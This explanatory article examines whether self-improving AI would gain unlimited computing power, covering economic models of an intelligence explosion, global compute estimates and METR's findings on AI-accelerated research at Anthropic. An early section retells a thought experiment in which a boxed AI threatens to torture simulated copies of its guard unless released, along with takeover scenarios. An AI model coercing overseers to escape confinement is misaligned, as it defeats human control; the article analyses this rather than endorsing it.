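# Self-Improving AI, Computing Power, and the Race Between Friendly and Unfriendly Projects

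## The claim, its origin and the words it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve the AI systems that come after them. Since the 2000s, some writers on the risks of AI have argued that a system far enough into this loop would soon have all the computing power it needed for any purpose, such as simulating people and whole worlds or carrying out a plan that wrecks the real world. On this view, the only remaining question is whether the first AI to reach that point will have goals that are good for people or disastrous for them. Much of the early debate took place on internet forums, where people often raised the argument in passing to answer someone who doubted a stranger scenario.

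### A threat from inside a box

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who writes on the risks of AI, posted a strange scenario to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. A man called Dave is guarding a powerful AI. Its makers have shut it in a "box", where it can only compute and talk to Dave through a text terminal. Dave could let it out but has so far declined. The AI then tells him that unless he releases it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for a thousand subjective years, meaning years as the copy experiences them, however fast the computer runs.

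Dave might not be moved by that, so the AI adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and live through the same conversation, and that only the copies who refuse will be tortured. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

If there are N copies and one original, and none of them can tell which he is, each should put his chance of being the original at 1 in N + 1. Scott Alexander retells the story in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*, where he calls it "simulation capture" and uses a million copies, which makes the chance 1 in 1,000,001. Because the copies all reason like the original, if any of them accepts the argument, so does the real Dave, who controls a real switch.

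Most of the people who answered Armstrong said they would reset the machine, and they gave many reasons, some of them about bargaining and blackmail. Several commenters doubted that an AI could reconstruct a person's mind from a short typed conversation. Another granted that the AI might be much smarter than a human, but doubted that it would have the processing power to simulate a near-perfect human millions of times over, at enormous speed, before anyone let it out. To carry out the threat, the AI would have to simulate several billion years of human experience on the hardware in the box.

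One commenter answered the second objection by conceding the point about hardware and moving the threat into the future. In this version, the AI need not torture anybody before Dave reaches the switch, but can commit now to doing so later if it escapes by some other route, using the computing power it would gain. The commenter credited the idea to Rolf Nelson, who had proposed a similar threat in the opposite direction, to deter dangerous AIs. Another reader argued similarly that an AI that had taken over the world should be able to make perfect simulations, so the story works better as a threat about what comes afterwards.

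That reply saves the thought experiment, but it replaces a doubtful claim about one confined computer with a far bigger claim about the world. It assumes that computing power, which is scarce today, stops being scarce for an AI that gets loose. Nobody in the exchange worked out how much would be needed or where it would come from. Popular versions were no more careful. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* raised the number of copies to a trillion and accounted for the computation by calling the AI's computational power "incomprehensibly excessive".

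### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the bigger claim goes like this.

1. There is a self-improvement threshold, a point past which AI progress keeps accelerating with no added chips or people.
2. Beyond that point, scarce computing power does not stop the process.
3. The AI can also get more computing power, and quickly.
4. What it then has is enough for a simulation of people and worlds, or for a destructive plan.
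5. So what matters is whether a friendly or an unfriendly AI crosses the threshold first, because the first to cross wins.

The first step descends from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. It almost implies the second step, but a process might start without any new chips and still run short of them a year later.

Most of the five steps appear together in another LessWrong post of 2010, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* ("going FOOM" is forum slang for explosive self-improvement), though the post is about what happens if the explosion doesn't occur. Apart from humanity destroying itself first, it gives two ways that could happen. Chips might reach a physical limit, so that the necessary computing power stays unaffordable for generations. Or programs might reach a limit, so that an AI clever enough to rewrite itself would find no better version to write.

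The post argues that a stalled AI could still be strong enough to dominate society, and it illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a supercomputer runs at 10²⁰ operations per second and improves itself until it hits a hard limit at 10²⁵. Suppose also that it would take 10³⁶ to carry out "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky under which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on that. The stalled AI would fall short of this by a factor of a hundred billion, but it might still manage to take over cars, satellites and factories. The post says its figures are probably off by many orders of magnitude, so they are not evidence of how much computation is really needed. They do illustrate a possibility that the five steps leave out, that doing good with great power might need far more computation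 than doing harm.

The post also contains the third and fifth steps. An AI that gets smarter as it takes over more of the internet, and takes over more as it gets smarter, will not grow at the same rate as its rivals. Whichever AI reaches a given size first will probably grow faster from there, until it has everything. The post also mentions Yudkowsky's worry that somebody will finish an unfriendly AI of this kind before a friendly one is ready, and asks whether anyone is doing anything about it besides hurrying to finish the friendly one.

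Commenters disagreed about how much the hardware matters. One argued that a faster computer can search more programs for a good one and can also make do with a less efficient one, so whoever owns a big computer farm has a lead of perhaps five to ten years over everyone else. Another thought the decisive ideas were unlikely to depend on having ten or a hundred times more computing power. This commenter had once used every available cycle on a supercomputer for research on factory scheduling, and reckoned that an old 286 (a 1980s PC) would have produced practically the same paper.

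That disagreement affects step 5 as well as step 2. If computing power holds progress back, the first project to cross the threshold will improve slowly at first, and the others will have time to catch up. If it doesn't, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Step 4 depends less on the earlier steps. An AI that never crossed any threshold might still be able to carry out a destructive plan, in which case the danger remains even if the first three steps fail.

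### Counting computing power

People in AI call computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a thousand seconds does 10¹⁸ FLOP. With numbers this large, mainly the exponent matters. Each step up in the exponent is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and many estimates in this subject are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

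NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, lists its current Rubin processor at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for numbers stored in 16 bits. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 127 million years to match one second of the chip's work. With less precise 8-bit numbers the chip reaches 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and with 4-bit numbers it reaches 35 × 10¹⁵ in training, so a speed quoted without its precision can be misleading by nearly a factor of ten. The 16-bit figure is the most cautious of the three, but all are peak speeds, and real programs reach only part of them.

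The best public estimates of the world's AI computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It counts chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, or 12 million if chips take six months to install rather than three. The reference page *Compute & Hardware* counts an H100 as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is about right for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 16 million H100s come to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s.

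A leading AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All the world's AI chips together perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or a little under 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP per day.

The second figure is already going out of date. The stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would put it nearer 5 × 10²² FLOP/s by now. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. FLOP/s is good enough for questions about orders of magnitude, but it doesn't capture everything that makes a chip useful. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times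 over a year in which raw 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times.

The supercomputer imagined in the 2010 post would now be one large data centre. A 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips by NVIDIA's figures and does 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The post's stalled AI, at a made-up 10²⁵ FLOP/s, would need about five hundred times the compute of all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 combined, so it couldn't get there by breaking into other people's data centres and would have to build more hardware.

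How the chips are used matters as well as how many there are. To train a model, a program works through an enormous amount of data and adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The main training run happens once per model and takes a very large amount of FLOP. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes little computation per answer but continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so the total is large for a company with a billion users. Researchers also use chips for experiments, which are trial runs to find out what works before they commit to a big training run.

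Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of what was then running worldwide. In 2025 it used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving its users. At least in 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments matter most for self-improvement, because an AI that does AI research has to test its ideas as human researchers do. But the split between research and products is a business decision. A company in OpenAI's position could roughly double its compute for research and training immediately, without buying more chips, by switching off its products.

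### Friendly and unfriendly

Yudkowsky calls an AI "friendly", regardless of its manners, if its goals would be good for people when carried out with great power, and "unfriendly" if they would be disastrous, whatever its makers intended. The standard example of an unfriendly AI is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it would use the metal around it, and eventually everything else, to make paperclips. Vice's version of the box story leaves open whether the AI inside is sinister, benevolent or apathetic. Under Yudkowsky's definition, an apathetic AI with enough power would also count as unfriendly.

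The words "with great power" matter too. A feeble system with dreadful goals is unfriendly and, for the time being, harmless.

Whether a project is friendly depends on what its system would do, not on the laboratory's intentions. One reader of *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* described the race as white hats against black hats and recommended making sure that the white hats had more money. But if the white hats don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend, their project is unfriendly too, and better funding gets it to the threshold sooner.

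"Good for people" is also unclear, since people disagree about what is good. In the same comments, a reader asked why an AI that followed the average of all human preferences should count as friendlier than one that followed his own, since he expected the average to permit a list of cruelties. Others answered that an AI pursuing one man's goals at everyone else's expense was unfriendly by definition, but they did not settle the question. The race argument still works with a somewhat vague definition, because nearly everybody would call the outcomes it warns about disastrous. But sorting the projects into friendly and unfriendly is a simplification. The post itself suggests a "marginally Friendly" AI as a stopgap. It would have no grand plans for humanity, and its only job would be to keep the world roughly as it is and shut down any other AI that was growing too fast.

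It is harder than it looks to judge whether Armstrong's boxed AI is friendly. Many readers took its threat of torture as proof that it was unfriendly, and the threat is strong evidence. But Armstrong added a postscript asking what Dave should do if he knew, from the AI's design, that it was trustworthy. One commenter reasoned that if Dave had very good reason to believe the AI was friendly, and it still thought its freedom was worth such a threat, then perhaps it was a mistake to keep it in the box.

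## When AI research starts to sustain its own acceleration

I. J. Good's 1965 paper gave the original reason for expecting a self-improvement threshold. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

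A better designer may not make faster progress if the next design is harder to find, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as an example of treating full automation as if it guaranteed acceleration. Suppose each machine is 10% better at design than the last. If each step takes 5% more work than the one before, it takes nearly 5% less time, and Good is right. If each step takes 20% more work, it takes about 9% more time, so progress slows down even though the machines still design better machines without human help.

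Other industries look more like the slow case. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. AI might differ because AI systems can help with the research that improves them, which a better strain of wheat cannot do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier version of the threshold in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how strongly it resists improvement. At the "crossover" point, the system starts to supply most of that effort. After the crossover, its abilities grow by a steady percentage if recalcitrance stays constant, a rising percentage if recalcitrance falls, and a falling percentage if it rises. So a system can pass Bostrom's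 crossover without passing the self-improvement threshold.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different situations:

- AI helps with research, as a coding assistant does. This is already happening.
- AI automates research. Cunningham and colleagues set the bar at improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company could still choose to employ people after that.
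- Progress sustains its own acceleration, so that it keeps speeding up while the number of people and chips stays fixed.

AI can help with AI research without automating it, and automating the research doesn't necessarily accelerate progress. Progress can also accelerate without complete automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which people always do some of the research, but progress can still explode if their share shrinks fast enough. So people can predict that AI will soon do all AI research, or that AI progress will soon explode, and either prediction could come true without the other.

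### When each doubling pays for the next

Both papers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation. In Tadepalli's notation it is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. Here it can stand for software efficiency, so if A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. R is research effort, and δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed team could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it would add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

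Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to software research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, software improvements can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even with fixed hardware, known as a software intelligence explosion.

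Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 1.2, which Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden derived from the history of computer vision, and another of 0.83, which Ege Erdil and colleagues derived from computer chess.

Take r = 1.2 first, and assume no duplicated work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the new doubling takes only 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.83, each doubling takes about 2.3 times as much research as the last, and twice the workforce needs 1.15 times as long to do it. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

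| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.7 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 7.6 months | 12 months | 21.2 months |
| 10th doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 43.1 months |
| All ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 20.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. If the r = 1.2 column went on forever, it would fit infinitely many doublings into a little over nine years, though physical limits would stop it long before that. Even the r = 0.83 column contains a great deal of progress, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and a rival who starts a few months behind stays within reach.

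The difference between 1.2 and 0.83 is small compared with the uncertainty in each. The range for computer vision is 0.4 to 3.6, and the range for chess is 0.53 to 1.12. The most relevant estimate in Tadepalli's list is probably Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's for language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Their estimate is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years, so an error in either rate causes an error in r. Compute for experiments was also growing in those years, and if research depends on compute as well as researchers, r would be lower with the hardware fixed.

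The equation also assumes that every improvement speeds up research at once. In practice, a better training method helps only after somebody has used it to train a new model and deployed that model, which can take months. (A trick that makes existing models run faster helps immediately.) In the r = 1.2 column, the seventh doubling takes six months. If a new generation of models also takes six months, later doublings can't keep arriving on the schedule in the table. Progress can still accelerate, because each generation may bring a bigger jump than the last, but it comes in steps and no longer reaches infinity by a fixed date.

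### Is the loop strong enough today?

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so r alone can't settle whether today's progress sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues work out a test that fits the present, when people and AI do the research together. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much software efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort, which is r as measured from the past;
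2. how much research effort, in effect, grows when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration. They take the first quantity to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Multiplying compute by 2.7 has typically added about 6.5 points, and they assume that the same gain in software efficiency would add as much. One extra point then takes roughly 15% more software efficiency, which takes roughly 15% more research effort.

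So the loop sustains itself if one extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For scale, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

There is almost no data on the second quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues rely on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. That is below 15%, so they conclude that progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet.

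The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, it means Anthropic gains as much from AI assistance as it would if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article calls this very unlikely. If the true gain is twofold, the 9% drops to about 4%. Research also needs compute, so faster engineers raise total research effort by less than their own speed-up.

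The average over 16 points could also understate the current figure, because the rate may have risen recently. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is growing.

The threshold could also be wrong. Their figure for software progress, a tripling each year, comes from a 2024 estimate, and they also list a newer estimate by Ho of ten times a year. With Ho's figure and all other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But the other inputs have probably changed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort must have grown faster too, which raises the threshold again. The calculation is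 most useful for showing which numbers the companies would have to publish.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects to models that measure research effort with a single number. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one. Neither seems plausible, so he separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. He finds that a software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

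If only efficiency improves, the work that people must do limits how fast research can go. Suppose people must do half of all research tasks. If AI work can't substitute for any of theirs, research can go at most twice as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. Tadepalli assumes that AI work can partly substitute for human work (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, where 0 would mean no substitution), which raises the limit to nearly six times as fast. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing time.

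Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute AI needs to do the same work falls about 2.5-fold each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still required people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the time horizon to better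 software and the rest to more compute, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

Both conditions hold on these central estimates, though the efficiency condition only barely does. Cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. The uncertainty is far larger than that, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37% only the capability condition held, in 7% only the efficiency condition, and in the other 7% neither.

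Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the chance of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, which is thin. It mostly reflects how poorly researchers have measured one rate, the yearly improvement in AI software efficiency. One estimate is that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year, while another, which counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, is that it improves by less than 10%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

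The capability estimate is also less certain than its size suggests. It assumes that real research work has the same spread of lengths as the 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and that an AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. Choosing which problem to work on is an important part of research, but it is hard to say how many hours it takes. The model also treats an AI's ability to choose research directions better than any human as ordinary efficiency and gives it little weight, though some forecasters expect it to drive the whole explosion.

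Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, and Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually be strong enough if recent trends continued. Their respective answers, probably not yet and quite possibly later, are compatible.

### Evidence from inside the companies

AI companies have the best evidence but keep most of it private. A team from METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including data on unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November.

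Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

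In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate.

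Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The benchmark scores that METR could publish may therefore not be the strongest part of the case.

If METR is right, AI helps AI research a great deal, but that doesn't show that progress has passed the self-improvement threshold. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and a one-time increase in speed could happen with r well below 1. To show that acceleration sustains itself, researchers would need more than one year of data, and the pace would have to keep rising by more than the added chips and people explain.

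Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet them. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already meets them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

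A company could meet Anthropic's two conditions by doubling its pace once and staying there. Cotra also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The quantity r is supposed to measure whether the acceleration compounds.

Forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even if this forecast about automation comes true, progress will keep accelerating only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

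OpenAI has published more direct figures on how much of the work its agents can do. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated that its agents succeed without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

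Success rates vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. This kind of unevenness motivates Tadepalli's capability condition. If people still have to write the difficult code, research can go only as fast as they write it, even if agents handle the monitoring perfectly.

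In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day as before coding agents. This is the most eye-catching figure but the least informative, and the company added that it almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that a researcher's total output has more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his assumption would be wrong if agents write long-winded code.

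### Diminishing returns and friction

Sceptics can accept all these measurements and still expect the acceleration to fade. One reason is that AI may be making the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which an AI researcher is like an apple picker who can reach only up to a certain height. It quickly strips the lower branches, and then progress slows until a taller picker comes along. This fits what many people have noticed when they set agents to optimize a piece of software, where the gains come quickly at first and then become very small.

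Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better code can make it no more than twice as fast on that chip. Steps that AI can't improve also limit the gains. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. In such cases, Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt", which looks like self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then ends.

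Research may get harder as the easier discoveries are made, but AI systems have also been taking on longer and harder tasks, and a stronger model can retry problems that the previous one couldn't solve. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but about a year of accelerated progress can't rule out a limit at higher levels of capability.

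Another sceptical reading is that the recent speed-up was a single jump. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that the model may simply have used more compute than the trend would predict. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimize for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. METR suggests nearly the opposite, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right.

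METR's access helps more in judging whether there was only a single jump. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. He argues that the unreleased models METR examined rule this out because they continue the faster trend. METR also had internal figures on training compute and still rejected compute growth as the explanation.

Friction also makes it difficult to turn faster work into faster results. OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the rise in code and experiments. People at the company still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. If agents produce ten times as many results and the same few people have to judge them, most will have to wait.

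That objection is weaker if AI can do the judging, and there is some evidence that it can. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by people and by its models. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But these were individual decisions about AI research, and choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next year is a different kind of judgement. It may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and AI has improved fastest where somebody can check the answer quickly.

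For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could keep getting better at improving its own software, and at programming and mathematics generally, while improving only slowly at messier work. Such a narrow explosion would satisfy the equation for r, but it would be less useful to an AI that needed to persuade people or run factories.

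Many researchers nevertheless underestimated how much AI progress would speed up over the past year. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the superforecasters 8%. Anthropic's progress has since roughly doubled in speed, on METR's main estimate. That is a different measure and less than a tripling, but it happened with more than two years left in the forecast period. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. He also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close a shortage of compute, or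 any other bottleneck, is to slowing progress.

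## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop self-improvement

AI researchers have to test their ideas by experiment, and experiments take compute. A fixed number of chips allows only so many trial runs, so a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. A sceptic can grant that cleverer researchers would waste fewer runs, but once they waste none, they can't go any faster. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more runs than the last. On this view, progress eventually slows down no matter how many researchers there are.

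The condition that r must be above 1 assumes that doubling the AI workforce doubles research effort, even if the number of experiments the workforce can learn from stays the same.

### A ceiling on speed

Tom Davidson put the objection in a precise form, before arguing against it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research group that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go.) The formula is one that economists use for production with two inputs, the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

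Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into research. All three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) sets the relative importance of compute and thinking, and Davidson uses 0.5.

The number ρ (rho) determines how well thinking can replace compute. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough thinking can make up for any lack of compute. If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other.

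To find the ceiling, hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. With a negative ρ, L^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so it shrinks towards zero. That leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(1/|ρ|)

At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times today's pace. At ρ = −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32 times.

Epoch AI had used −0.4 in an earlier version of the objection, because the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to about 100. The formula gives these speeds for different amounts of thinking, with compute fixed:

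| Thinking, compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

Even at the lowest of these ceilings, 5.7 times today's pace, five years would bring as much progress as 28 ordinary years. But the table doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. Once research effort stops growing, each year brings a smaller percentage improvement than the year before, so the pace falls further below the ceiling over time.

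Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, r still only has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, software can explode only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate, and if they did, human researchers would have produced an explosion by themselves. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r has to be above 1 divided by the weight on thinking, a threshold of 2 if the weights are equal. The estimate of r for language models is 1.89, which is well above the usual threshold of 1 but slightly below the equal-weight threshold of 2.

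### Two answers from the same data

A company that wants a given amount of research for the least money will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How far it shifts depends on how well compute and people can replace each other, so its past spending is evidence about σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

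They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from company accounts where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. They took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and assumed that every company used a third as much for research in every year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

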